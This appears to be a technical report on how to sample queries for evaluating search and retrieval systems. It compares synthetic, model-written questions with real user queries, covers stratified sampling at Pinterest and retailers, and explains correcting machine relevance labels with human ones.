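Search engines can often handle a query that nobody has entered before. An example from He and colleagues is "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant". The first time anyone entered it, as far as they could tell, both of the engines they studied returned excellent results, because the engines already had data on each part of the query. Queries about a new payroll system or a breaking news story are different because the user's need is also new.

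The popularity of some queries changes much faster than that of others. Kulkarni, Teevan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Temporal Query Dynamics*, contrast "earthquake", which occasionally spikes, with "youtube", which stays fairly constant. They also point out that relevance changes: the Wikipedia page on earthquakes is always relevant to the query "earthquake", but the New York Times is relevant only after a major earthquake. A labelled set can therefore go out of date even if people keep sending the same queries, because the right answers have changed.

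### Common queries get better results

Search engines don't handle rare and common queries equally well, so a set that leaves out the rare ones may not give a fair average. Downey, Dumais and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding the Relationship between Searchers' Queries and Information Goals*, studied two weeks of browsing in June 2006 by people who had agreed to share data through a browser toolbar. The researchers called a query rare if it occurred in the second week but not in the first.

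People clicked on a result after 57.9% of rare queries, compared with 72.5% of other queries. They searched again after 35.7% of rare queries, compared with 20.7% of others. *Heads and Tails*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that search engines do worse on rare queries.

Clicks are an imperfect sign of success, since people also click on disappointing pages. Downey and colleagues also excluded every session without a click, so their click rates are too high for both common and rare queries, and probably more so for rare ones. They checked whether query length, ranking, session length or task difficulty could explain the pattern, and it persisted.

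Popular queries seem to get higher click rates than rare ones mostly because they are easier, rather than because the search engine has more data on them. He and colleagues found that click rates across all queries rose by roughly 20% as past clicks accumulated, but the queries with many clicks were different queries from those with few. So they followed about 18,000 queries that started out rare and gathered 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within a year. The click rate on these queries rose by only about two percentage points over the first thousand clicks.

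A labelled set that leaves out rare queries therefore makes a system look better than it is. If a quarter of all searches were rare by Downey and colleagues' definition, the overall click rate would be 68.9%, and a test on common queries alone would overstate it by almost four points. A team that asks colleagues to think of typical queries is likely to make this mistake.

People who invent test questions are also likely to miss the odd things users type. The single letter "m" was the 51st most popular query in the AOL log. *Popular Queries* suggests that users typing a web address pressed enter just before the final letter of ".com", then typed the letter and pressed enter again.

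### Questions from a model and questions from students

Many organisations have no query log when they first need a test, because nobody has used the system yet. A common solution is to give a language model the documents and have it write questions that the documents answer. These synthetic queries cost almost nothing, so a team can generate thousands. But their distribution reflects the documents and the model's tendencies, not what users want.

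Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' own for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches the faculty's web pages and documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. They used Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, to generate 1,851 questions from the documents. They also surveyed students for questions they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 322 questions from 89 people.

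| | Synthetic questions | Student questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the most requested page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share of the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Without a single source page to score against | 0% | 49% |

The model generated full sentences, such as one asking which administrative requirements students have to fulfil before they can register for another semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?" The topics also differed. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of student questions and 8.3% of synthetic ones, while internships came up more than four times as often in the synthetic questions as in the students'. No synthetic questions fell in the academic calendar category, which made up 7.5% of student questions.

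For 157 of the 322 student questions (the last row of the table), the two annotators could not name a single page that held the answer. Some of these questions depended on the student's own circumstances, some needed live data that the documents didn't contain, and some were too vague. This row may matter most, because a model that writes questions from documents never produces such cases. A synthetic test therefore can't show whether the chatbot declines sensibly or makes something up. Class schedules were the most common topic and had the lowest share of questions with a single source page, at 47%.

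Kucia and Gawlik could therefore score only 165 student questions. They compared three ways of searching, and counted a search as successful if the question's one correct page appeared in the top five results. Dense search compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of the documents, and hybrid search adds exact keyword matching. ChromaDB and Qdrant are databases that store the documents.

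| Search method | Synthetic | Student | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

All three methods score 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the synthetic test. With an 80% threshold, all three would have passed the synthetic test and failed on the students' questions.

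The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain this. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsamples of 165 synthetic questions and scored hybrid search on each. The scores averaged 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points and a minimum of 82.4%. They also compared the mix of topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Subsamples of 165 differed from the full synthetic set by 0.016 bits on average, while the student questions differed from it by 0.203 bits.

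The mix of topics is also not enough to explain the drop in scores. The drop remained significant when Kucia and Gawlik compared questions within the same category, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared. Reweighting the synthetic questions to match students' interests would therefore leave much of the gap. The one large shared category without the drop was class schedules, where a student's one-word query easily matched the main schedule page and the model's elaborate questions did not.

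A system that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would succeed on 54.5% of the students' 165 questions, matching the best of the real methods. It has the benefit of hindsight, because those same questions determine which pages are most requested. On the synthetic set, the same approach scores only 23.3%. When demand is this concentrated, part of any score comes from handling a few pages well, and readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

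The students' figures are limited by coming from a survey rather than a log. Respondents may have typed shorter questions than they would put to a working chatbot, as Kucia and Gawlik concede. The questions came from 89 people, several from each, so they give less information than 165 independent draws would. Removing duplicates also took out some of the repetition that real traffic would have. The 54.5% success rate covers only the 165 questions with a source page. Over the full 322, the rate could be anywhere from 28%, if the chatbot handled all the other 157 badly, to 77%, if it handled them all well.

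None of these problems comes close to explaining a drop of 30 points or more. There is strong evidence that the synthetic score was far too high, but the true success rate remains quite uncertain.

### What encyclopedia users needed

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses real traffic from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles and a search system that answers questions from them. The system declines to answer if it retrieves no source. Hussain and Nielbo call the share of queries with at least one retrieved source "coverage". This report calls it "retrieval rate" because it is a property of the search system and is unrelated to query coverage.

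Researchers wanted to know whether every query needs help from a language model before the search. In one method, called HyDE, a model writes an imaginary answer and the system then looks for articles that resemble it. HyDE took 96 seconds per answer on average, compared with 37 for ordinary hybrid search. On 1,000 queries from an encyclopedia's logs, hybrid search had a retrieval rate of 72.2% and HyDE 86.4%.

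The headline figures for queries needing a language model's help, over 90% of synthetic queries and 27.8% of real ones, measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found no source. The synthetic figure seems to reflect how often the model-assisted methods found a source, which was 93–95% of the time. Hybrid search found a source for 62–79% of synthetic queries, depending on the set, so only about 21–38% would have needed help by the rule used for real queries.

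A fairer comparison is how much HyDE adds to hybrid search. It raised the retrieval rate by 14.2 points on real queries and by 32.9 points on synthetic queries in keyword style. So the synthetic test overstated the value of the slower method by a factor of about two, not more than three.

The keyword queries were an attempt to fix the problem of length. The original synthetic queries averaged 21.5 words, even though the prompt had included real queries as examples of style. A second model then cut each one down to a short search phrase. The shortened queries averaged 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real queries, yet they greatly inflated HyDE's advantage.

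Length was evidently not the main difference. Real users tend to name a topic, as in "human anatomy", and the encyclopedia has an article with roughly that title. The shortened synthetic queries describe a topic instead, as in "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". They are also more uniform. About 95% are in keyword style, compared with 40% of the real queries. The real queries also include single words, phrases and full sentences.

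The difference between real and synthetic queries affected which system scored best. Hussain and Nielbo built a step-by-step method that tries hybrid search first and calls a language model only if that finds nothing. They rated answers from 1 to 5, giving a 1 whenever the system found no source. On real queries, the step-by-step method averaged 4.08, against 3.94 for using HyDE every time, and was about a third faster. On the keyword-style synthetic queries, using HyDE every time scored 0.14 higher. A team that tested only on those synthetic queries would have chosen the slower method and given its users worse answers.

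A language model rated the answers, but three people who rated 100 of them gave similar scores, which ranked the methods in the same order. Because a missing source scores 1, the results depend mostly on the retrieval rate. HyDE's value would be different for a system that answers from general knowledge when it finds nothing.

### Where synthetic queries gave the same ranking

The best evidence in favour of synthetic queries comes from *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). It describes a test of 35 passage-ranking runs, each a set of results from one version of a search system. The final set had 82 queries: 51 from users of Microsoft's search engine Bing, 18 from the language model GPT-4, and 13 from a smaller model, T5. Human assessors labelled the results for all of them.

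The systems rank in much the same order on the synthetic queries as on the real ones, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85. The 35 runs form 595 pairs, so about 45 pairs are ordered differently in the two rankings. Some of those reversals are surely due to random error, since one ranking is based on 31 queries and the other on 51.

The TREC queries had passed through several filters, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the Danish and Polish ones. To make the synthetic queries, the organisers sampled 1,000 passages at random and had GPT-4 discard any that made little sense on their own. They then chose T5 queries that matched the previous year's real queries in length and in the number of words shared with the passage. Finally, the assessors rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant results. They kept 13 of the 48 T5 queries they saw and 18 of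 the 49 from GPT-4.

The real queries were also unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. They came from the 10–20% of English Bing queries that a classifier labelled as answerable with a short passage. The filter was meant to remove searches for a particular site, such as "youtube", requests for recipes, and attempts to buy something. Assessors then kept 51 of the 147 queries they saw. So the track compared well-formed synthetic questions with the part of real traffic that most resembles them. Such a filter would probably have removed almost half of what students asked in Warsaw.

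Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, later examined the same collection for bias. They conclude that synthetic data can distort absolute scores considerably but has less effect on comparisons between systems. With human labels, and after allowing for features such as query length, nDCG was about 0.06 higher on GPT-4's queries than on the others. They report that systems built on GPT models did better on queries from GPT-4. Craswell and colleagues had noticed a slight effect of this kind but found no clear evidence of bias. Rahmani and colleagues' regression can't show whether this bias exists, because it has no term for GPT-based systems on GPT-4 queries.

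The two papers also disagree about whether synthetic queries are harder than real ones. Craswell and colleagues found the T5 queries harder for every type of system, whereas Rahmani and colleagues describe synthetic queries from both models as easier. There were only 13 T5 queries, too few to show much about T5 queries in general. A difference in difficulty hardly matters for ranking systems, provided that it affects them all alike.

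### When a ranking carries over

That proviso can be made exact. Call a system's drop the amount by which its score falls when it moves from synthetic to real queries. For two systems A and B,

A's lead on real queries = A's lead on synthetic queries − (A's drop − B's drop)

If both systems' scores drop by the same amount, even 30 points, the lead stays the same. The order reverses only if the leading system's drop exceeds the other's by more than its lead.

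In Warsaw, hybrid search led dense search in the same database by 4.7 points on the synthetic questions. Hybrid search then dropped by 36.9 points and dense search by 30.4, which left hybrid search 1.8 points behind. The table adds two comparisons from the encyclopedia, using the keyword-style synthetic queries.

| Comparison | Lead on synthetic queries | Lead on real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, hybrid over dense search: success in the top five | 4.7 points | −1.8 points |
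| Encyclopedia, HyDE over hybrid search: retrieval rate | 32.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Encyclopedia, HyDE every time over step by step: rating from 1 to 5 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The results on the student questions suggest that hybrid search lost the advantage it had on the synthetic set, but Kucia and Gawlik go too far in calling this an inversion of the ranking. Hybrid search succeeded on 87 questions and the other method on 90, a deficit of 1.8 points. If only the top result counts, hybrid search is ahead by one question. If the two methods disagreed on a tenth of the questions, the 95% interval for hybrid's lead would run from about −6.6 to 3.0 points, which excludes the 4.7-point lead seen on the synthetic set. Since hybrid search took 1.7 times as long, the loss of its advantage is reason enough not to choose it.

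The systems at TREC were much further apart. Their nDCG over the top ten results ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, so most pairs could keep their order even if one system's score dropped somewhat more than the other's. Two good systems have closer scores, so a small difference in their drops can reverse their order.

The drops are most likely to differ when the systems differ in something that the synthetic queries exaggerate. In the two recent studies, synthetic queries biased the results for keyword matching in opposite directions. The long synthetic questions in the Warsaw study contained many words from the source pages, which favoured keyword matching. In the Danish study, synthetic queries used a wider vocabulary than the articles, which made keyword matching look less useful than it was. A team therefore can't correct for synthetic queries with a simple rule such as "discount the keyword method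 a little". It is safer to compare two versions of one system that process queries in the same way, because their drops will probably be similar.

For a threshold claim, the drop does not cancel out in this way, so all of it counts. If the team in the running example had tested its tool on 300 synthetic questions and found 255 successes, the interval from 80.5% to 88.6% would still be correct, but only for questions that this model writes from these documents.

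Synthetic questions are more useful for testing the no-failure claim. They cover pages that few people ask about, and in Warsaw they covered three times as many source pages as the students' questions did. If the tool can't find the only page on visa letters when a question almost quotes it, the team has found a fault worth fixing, whatever share of traffic it affects. A success is less informative, since a real user may word the request quite differently.

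Kucia and Gawlik advise collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, in addition to the synthetic ones. For a score near 50%, a random sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and a sample of 50 has about fourteen. These samples are more than enough to detect a drop as large as the one Kucia and Gawlik found, but too small to choose between two similar tools, which would take about 700 queries in the running example.

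## How operators of deployed search systems draw their samples

Once a search system has users, its operator can draw test queries from a log instead of inventing them. The same system can get different scores depending on how the queries are drawn. The table lists the common sampling designs and what a plain average of the results measures for each.

| Design | What the plain average describes | What it misses |
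|---|---|---|
| Every distinct query has the same chance | Distinct queries | Most of the weight of popular queries |
| Every search has the same chance | Searches | Detail on small topics |
| Each distinct query has a chance proportional to its frequency | Searches | Detail on small topics |
| A set number from each part of the traffic | The mix that the operator chose | The real mix, until someone adds weights |
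| Every user session has the same chance | Sessions | The extra searches in long sessions |
| Only the most frequent queries | Those queries | Everything else |

### Searches and distinct queries

In Lewandowski's T-Online log, 1.1% of the distinct queries (14,854 of 1,331,907) accounted for half of all searches. If an analyst removed duplicates from that log and drew 300 queries at random, the sample would contain about three of these frequent queries on average, so three queries would represent half the traffic.

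Drawing log lines with repetitions left in, as in the running example, gives every search the same chance of being selected, but the sample still contains many rare queries. The Chinese search company Baidu has released relevance labels for about 7,000 queries, which it drew at random from a month of search sessions, according to *Multi-Feature Integration for Perception-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2023). In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found only 12.7% of these queries in about 1.8 million of Baidu's other sessions.

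An analyst who has only a list of distinct queries and their counts can get the same result by drawing each query with probability proportional to its count. OpenSource Connections' *How to succeed with explicit relevance evaluation using Probability-Proportional-to-Size sampling* recommends this method. It can also save work, because a query drawn several times needs to be labelled only once. The analyst still has to weight each query by the number of times it was drawn. The 16 most popular T-Online queries, for example, would take about 30 of 300 draws, so counting each query once would give them at most about 6% of the average instead of 10%.

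### Cleaning the log

OpenSource Connections advises starting with 50 queries and rejecting any that people can't judge with confidence, such as "2" or "buy". It estimates that writing down what the users wanted takes an hour, and that rating 500 results from two systems takes another hour and 40 minutes.

Rejecting vague queries makes labelling easier, but the sample then no longer represents all searches. Suppose a tenth of searches are too vague to judge, and the system satisfies 40% of the people who send them and 90% of the people who send the rest. Its success rate over all searches is 85%, but a sample without the vague queries will give a figure near 90%.

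Frequency cut-offs have a similar effect. *An IR-based Evaluation Framework for Web Search Query Segmentation* (2011) describes 500 queries from a month of Bing's Australian log, chosen only from queries that occurred at least five times and were five to eight words long. That suited a test of methods for splitting long queries into phrases, but the set can't show how well Bing served Australians. Even a low cut-off can remove a lot of traffic. In the AOL log, queries that occurred only once or twice made up about a quarter of all searches.

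### Only the most frequent queries

Some teams label their 300 most frequent queries because those affect the most people. All other queries then have no chance of selection, so the set isn't a sample, and no weighting can correct for that. In the T-Online log, the top 150 queries accounted for 20% of searches and the top 837 for 30%, so the top 300 would account for perhaps 25%. If a system succeeded on 95% of those searches, its success rate over all searches could be anywhere from 24% to 99%.

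Labelling a few top queries and sampling the rest can give a slightly smaller standard error than sampling all searches at random. A team could label the 16 most popular T-Online queries, which make up a tenth of searches, and draw 284 searches at random from the remainder. If the system succeeds on 95% of searches in the top tenth and 84% of the others, the standard error is about 1.96 points, compared with 2.06 for 300 random searches. Labelling the top 150 queries and drawing only 150 searches from the rest would raise the standard error to about 2.5 points, because half the labels would go to a fifth of the traffic.

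### Sampling by session

A session is a series of searches that one person makes in a short time, often to find the same thing. Suppose 90 of 100 sessions consist of one successful search, and the other 10 consist of four failures followed by a success. Then 71% of searches succeed, the average success rate per session is 92%, and every session ends in success.

These figures differ because the ten difficult sessions contain 50 of the 140 searches. Those sessions get 36% of the weight in a sample of searches, compared with 10% in a sample of sessions. Sampling sessions is better for estimating how many visits go well, and it preserves context, such as the person's previous query. But searches in the same session are correlated, which reduces the effective sample size.

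### Strata and weights

An operator can ensure it has enough queries of each kind by dividing the traffic into strata and sampling each one separately. A common division is into head (very frequent), torso (moderately frequent) and tail (rare) queries. For example, a tool might succeed on 95% of head queries, 85% of torso queries and 60% of tail queries, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of searches respectively.

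If the team labels 100 random searches from each stratum, it can expect 95 + 85 + 60 = 240 successes in 300, or 80%. This raw mean is too low because the tail supplies a third of the labels but only a fifth of the traffic. The team should instead multiply each stratum's score by its share of traffic:

0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 85%

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) notes that a weighted mean of this kind is unbiased under a fixed design, with quotas set before anyone sees the outcomes. That guarantee doesn't hold if a team keeps labelling a stratum until the result looks good. The traffic shares also have to be right. If the head actually accounts for 40% of searches and the tail 30%, the same three scores give a weighted mean of 81.5%.

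Some studies deliberately take equal numbers of queries from different frequency groups. *On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results* (2011), which compares two search engines' result lists, did this with highly frequent, frequent and infrequent queries so that frequent ones would not bias the results. This is reasonable for studying how ranking methods differ, but it biases estimates of what users get unless someone weights the queries.

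### How much precision strata add

Strata can also reduce random error. The variance of a single search's outcome has two parts, one within the strata and one between them. With *W* for a stratum's share of traffic, *p*ₕ for its success rate and *p* for the overall rate,

*p*(1 − *p*) = sum of *W* *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + sum of *W*(*p*ₕ − *p*)²

0.1275 = 0.1100 + 0.0175

The 0.0175 comes from the chance that a random sample contains too many tail searches, which lowers the score, or too few, which raises it. If the team fixes the number of each type of search in proportion to its traffic, it prevents this and reduces the variance by 14%.

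The team can further reduce the variance of the weighted score by taking more labels from strata whose results vary more. Optimal allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes *n*ₕ, the number of labels in a stratum, proportional to *W* times the standard deviation within the stratum. For any allocation, the variance of the weighted score is the sum of *W*²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ over all strata.

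| Design | Labels in head, torso, tail | Standard error | Equivalent number of random searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 150, 90, 60 | 2.06 points | 300 |
| Proportional | 150, 90, 60 | 1.91 points | 348 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 1.82 points | 387 |
| Optimal | 104, 102, 94 | 1.81 points | 388 |

The gain is worth having but small. Equal allocation does almost as well as optimal allocation only because of the particular numbers used here. If the head accounted for 80% of searches, the torso 18% and the tail 2%, equal allocation would have a standard error of 1.86 points, compared with 1.52 for a simple random sample.

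With a few hundred labels, the better reason to use strata is to get a usable score for each stratum. With 100 tail searches, the tail's score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A random sample would contain about 60 tail searches, which would widen the margin to about 12 points.

### Pinterest's design

Two papers from Pinterest, a site where people search for and save images, describe a stratified sampling design in detail. They are a workshop paper, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025), and a fuller conference paper, *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026).

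Pinterest tests ranking changes with A/B experiments, in which one random group of users (one arm) gets the current ranking and another gets the new one. Clicks can rise even when results become less relevant, so Pinterest also has the results labelled for relevance. People used to do this at about ten cents a label, and a batch took two days. Now a model that Pinterest trained on human labels produces machine labels at 0.002 cents each, and a batch takes two hours. For 5,000 queries with 25 results in each arm, the labels cost about $5 instead of $25,000.

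The measurement works as follows:

1. A classifier assigns each query to an interest, such as beauty, women's fashion or art. Search volume puts it in the head, torso, tail or "single" group, the last being queries with fewer than ten searches.
2. Each combination of interest and popularity is a stratum, and optimal allocation determines how many queries to take from it.
3. For each sampled query, the model rates the top 25 results in both arms from 1 to 5.
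4. The query's score is a variant of nDCG that divides by the total for 25 perfect results. The lowest rating is 1, so the worst possible score is 0.2.
5. Pinterest combines the scores into an overall result and also reports effects by interest and popularity, with a correction for making many comparisons.

Another way of grouping queries by topic reduced the variance more, but Pinterest chose its own classifier because it was easier to run. The company also considered CUPED, which reduces random error by using data from before the experiment. It decided against CUPED partly because the sample would have had to consist of people who had recently repeated a query.

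Both papers report the same estimated deviations:

| Sample | Average | Queries | Estimated deviation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Plain | 2,000 | 0.184 | |
| Stratified | Stratified | 2,000 | 0.096 | 48% |
| Stratified | Plain | 5,000 | 0.094 | 49% |
| Stratified | Stratified | 5,000 | 0.061 | 67% |

The 52% and 51% that the papers give for the two middle reductions are actually the shares that remain. The last two rows show that a stratified sample loses much of its benefit if the analyst takes a plain average. Over the whole redesign, Pinterest's minimum detectable effect fell from 1.3–1.5% of the average score to at most 0.25%.

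### Why Pinterest gained more than the worked example

At 2,000 queries, stratification reduced the variance by 73% at Pinterest. In the worked example, proportional strata reduced it by 14% and optimal allocation by 23%. Pinterest's reduction was larger partly because its many strata separate easy queries from hard ones better than three popularity bands do. Wang and colleagues say that most of the variation in relevance is between queries, largely because queries differ in interest and popularity.

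The type of score probably matters as much. Within a stratum of similar queries, graded scores vary much less than pass/fail ones. Suppose the three bands in the worked example had average graded scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each. The variance within strata would be 0.0064 instead of 0.11, while the variance between them would still be 0.0175. Proportional stratification would then remove 73% of the total variance, as much as at Pinterest. A team that scores each query pass/fail, by success in the top five results, should expect a much smaller gain.

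The papers' numbers aren't quite consistent. The estimated deviation is described as the square root of the metric's variance, which shouldn't depend on the number of queries. Yet it falls from 0.096 at 2,000 queries to 0.061 at 5,000, almost exactly as a standard error would. The papers' formula for the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2σ²/*n*) divided by the average score, where σ is the deviation and *n* is the number of queries. Since the average can't exceed 1, the formula gives at least 1.6% for the table's first row and at least 0.34% for its last, both higher than the reported effects.

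If the column instead contains standard errors, as percentages of the average score, the last row is 0.24%, which fits. The first row is 0.73%, about half the old minimum detectable effect, which would make sense if Pinterest's human-labelled tests had only about 500 queries. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the papers' figure of tens of thousands of labels before the change. If the guess is right, the tenfold increase in queries contributed more to the improvement than stratification did.

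The formula also treats the two arms as independent samples, although Pinterest compares the same queries in both. Comparing each query with itself already removes most of the difference between easy and hard interests. Stratifying helps further only if the new ranking changes scores more in some strata than in others, so the gain from stratifying a paired comparison may be smaller than in the table.

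### Do the machine labels agree with people?

In the 2026 paper, the model gave the same rating as people 82.9% of the time and was within one point 94.2% of the time. For the text-only model in the 2025 paper, the figures were 73.7% and 91.7%. The table shows agreement by popularity. Kendall's τ compares how machine and human labels rank the queries by score. The errors are machine scores minus human scores, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

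| Queries | τ, US (2025) | τ, France (2025) | τ, Germany (2025) | Average error, US (2026) | Middle 80% of errors in the difference between arms, US (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.009 |
| Torso | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.022 | −0.009 to 0.008 |
| Tail | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.020 | −0.009 to 0.010 |
| Single | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.021 | −0.016 to 0.017 |
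| All | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.021 | −0.013 to 0.013 |

If most head queries score high, small errors are enough to change their order, so the low τ for these queries doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges them badly. The rarest queries have the widest spread of errors, which is a reason to check machine labels separately for queries of different popularity.

In the 2026 paper, τ for all US queries is 0.53, lower than the year before. The drop is probably due more to the newer data than to the newer model, because a text-only model of the earlier kind reached only 0.49 on that data.

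The model overestimates scores by about 0.02 in every popularity group, so a system with a true score of 0.79 would appear to score 0.81. This error mostly cancels out in comparisons between arms, where the average error in the difference is 0.001 or less in every US group.

Even so, small errors matter when a test is this sensitive. The smallest effect that Pinterest says it can detect, 0.25%, is at most 0.0025 on this scale. In the 2026 paper, the average error in the difference for Germany was −0.004, which is larger in magnitude. More machine labels would not reduce that error, but a smaller set of human labels can help correct it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still used human labels for experiments that changed the relevance ranking model, to avoid potential bias. That seems wise, since a ranking model and a labelling model may make the same mistakes.

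### Queries that only one arm receives

Pinterest leaves out any query that appears in only one arm of an experiment. Wang and colleagues call this a deliberate restriction of the target population and "not a structural bias toward high-volume queries".

But the restriction favours frequent queries. If two arms split all the traffic equally, a query searched only once can never appear in both. A query searched twice appears in both half the time, and one searched ten times almost always does. If each arm receives only 1% of traffic, even a query searched ten times has less than a 1% chance of appearing in both. The comparison can still be sound for the queries that remain, but it provides little evidence about the rarest searches, where the no-failure claim is hardest to support.

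### Test sets with a different mix from the traffic

Walmart's test of a model for finding relevant adverts used far more queries than most. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data*, describe 30,303 queries: 1,439 from the head, 21,185 from the torso and 7,679 from the tail. They say that possible tail queries are virtually unlimited and that they don't claim full coverage of them.

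Their overall score weights each band by its number of test queries, so the torso counts for 70%. nDCG over the top ten results rose from 0.878 with the old model to 0.923 with the new one. The paper also gives scores for each band, so readers can apply other weights. With the worked example's weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the old model would score 0.890 and the new one 0.937. The new model's lead hardly changes, because it did better in all three bands, but its score rises by 0.014.

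Two exclusions also limit which queries the Walmart scores cover. The test set contains none of the 4 million queries that supplied the training data, so the model can't benefit from memorised answers, but the scores apply only to other queries. Rokon and colleagues left out queries for which only one of the two systems returned results. These were under 2% of the total, so including them could have changed the lead of 0.045 by at most about 0.02.

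Operators also depart from the traffic mix on purpose. *RAIR* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for the Chinese shopping site Taobao that tests how well AI models judge whether a product matches a query. The team sampled queries by industry, then cut back the largest categories to "flatten the distribution", because fashion may dominate one shopping site and electronics another. None of the 14 industries exceeds 15% of the general set. This makes sense for comparing models that many shops might use, but the average score doesn't reflect Taobao's own traffic. The mix of cases can change the score considerably, since GPT-5 judged 84.5% of the general cases correctly but 68.1% of a separate set of hard ones.

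Amazon went further and selected difficult queries. In *Shopping Queries Dataset*, Reddy, Màrquez and colleagues (2022) explain that most of the frequent shopping queries are easy, so a random sample would be of little interest to researchers. They looked for queries on which several of Amazon's own models made more mistakes, and for queries with features such as negation ("energy bar without nuts"). Exact matches make up 65.2% of the labelled results in the full set of about 130,000 queries, and 43.7% in a smaller version without the easier queries.

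Choosing queries that an existing system fails on can also distort a comparison with that system. In the running example, the old tool failed on 55 queries, of which the new tool answered 20. On those 55 alone, the new tool would score 20 and the old tool 0. The new tool failed on 45, of which the old tool answered 10, so testing only those 45 would favour the old tool. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on the models they used, though using several should make it less one-sided.

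Training data can have a different mix of queries from the traffic without harm, because nobody uses it to estimate an average. When the American retailer Target built a training set of about 20 million pairs, it reduced the share of large categories such as home and clothing and raised that of smaller ones such as gifts (*Retail Product Search*, 2026).

### What company reports leave out

Company reports are good evidence that a design is practical and of roughly what it costs. They can also show that a new system beat an old one on the company's own queries. Walmart backed up its result with a two-week experiment on live traffic, which didn't depend on anyone's choice of test queries. The share of adverts that people clicked rose by 1.4%.

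The reports are weaker evidence about how much another organisation would gain. Companies have more reason to publish designs that worked than ones that didn't, and outsiders can rarely check the figures. Pinterest's papers don't give the average score, the number of strata or each stratum's share of traffic, so a reader can't recalculate the minimum detectable effects or tell what the estimated deviations mean.

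A released test set is also less useful to others when it omits what share of traffic its queries represent. The furniture retailer Wayfair published 480 queries with about 233,000 relevance labels. *WANDS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company grouped tens of millions of searches by where the search came from, whether the shopper engaged with the results, and popularity, then picked both frequent and infrequent queries from each group. But the released query file contains only an identifier, the text and a product class for each query. Without each query's frequency or group, nobody outside the company can use a score on this set to estimate how well a system would perform for Wayfair's shoppers. Baidu's labelled queries at least come with a frequency band, as *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1* (2023) notes, so researchers can score common and rare queries separately.

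Scores by stratum also let an organisation with a different mix of traffic estimate its own success rate. Suppose a company considering the tool in the worked example has 40% of its searches in the tail and 30% in each of the other bands. If the tool did as well in each band as before, the company could expect a success rate of 78%, below the 80% threshold, instead of 85%.

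## Experiments that extend human labels with machine labels

The 300 labelled queries leave a margin of error of about four points, and people are too slow to label thousands more. A language model can label them cheaply, as Pinterest's does, but it makes mistakes. One compromise is to have the model label thousands of queries, measure its average error against a few hundred human labels, and subtract that error from the model's result. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI).

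### Subtracting the model's error

Suppose the team in the running example draws another 10,000 searches at random from the same log, and a model labels the top five results for each. By these machine labels, the tool succeeds on 88% of the searches. The model also labels the 300 queries that people have judged. It passes 267 of them, or 89%, where people passed 255, or 85%. The model is therefore four points too generous on these queries, and the team takes four points off the 88%:

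corrected score = machine score on the 10,000 + (human score − machine score on the 300)

84% = 88% + (85% − 89%)

Both sets are random samples of the same searches, so the two machine scores have the same average over repeated samples. They cancel on average and leave the human score, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is.

The random error has two parts. One comes from estimating the model's error on only *n* human-labelled queries, and the other from scoring only *N* of all the searches:

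standard error = √(*s*ₑ²/*n* + *s*ₘ²/*N*)

Here *s*ₑ² is the variance of the human score minus the machine score for each query, and *s*ₘ² is the variance of the machine scores. In the example, people and the model disagree on 30 of the 300 queries. The model passes 21 that people fail and fails 9 that people pass. The difference is therefore −1 for 21 queries, 1 for 9 and 0 for the other 270, which gives a variance of 0.0984. The machine scores have a variance of 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.1056. The standard error is 1.84 points, compared with 2.06 from the human labels alone. Without the model, the team would need about 377 human-labelled queries to get the same precision.

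### Why 10,000 machine labels add so little

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the first term, which depends on the 300 queries. Even with a million machine-labelled searches, the standard error would be 1.81 points.

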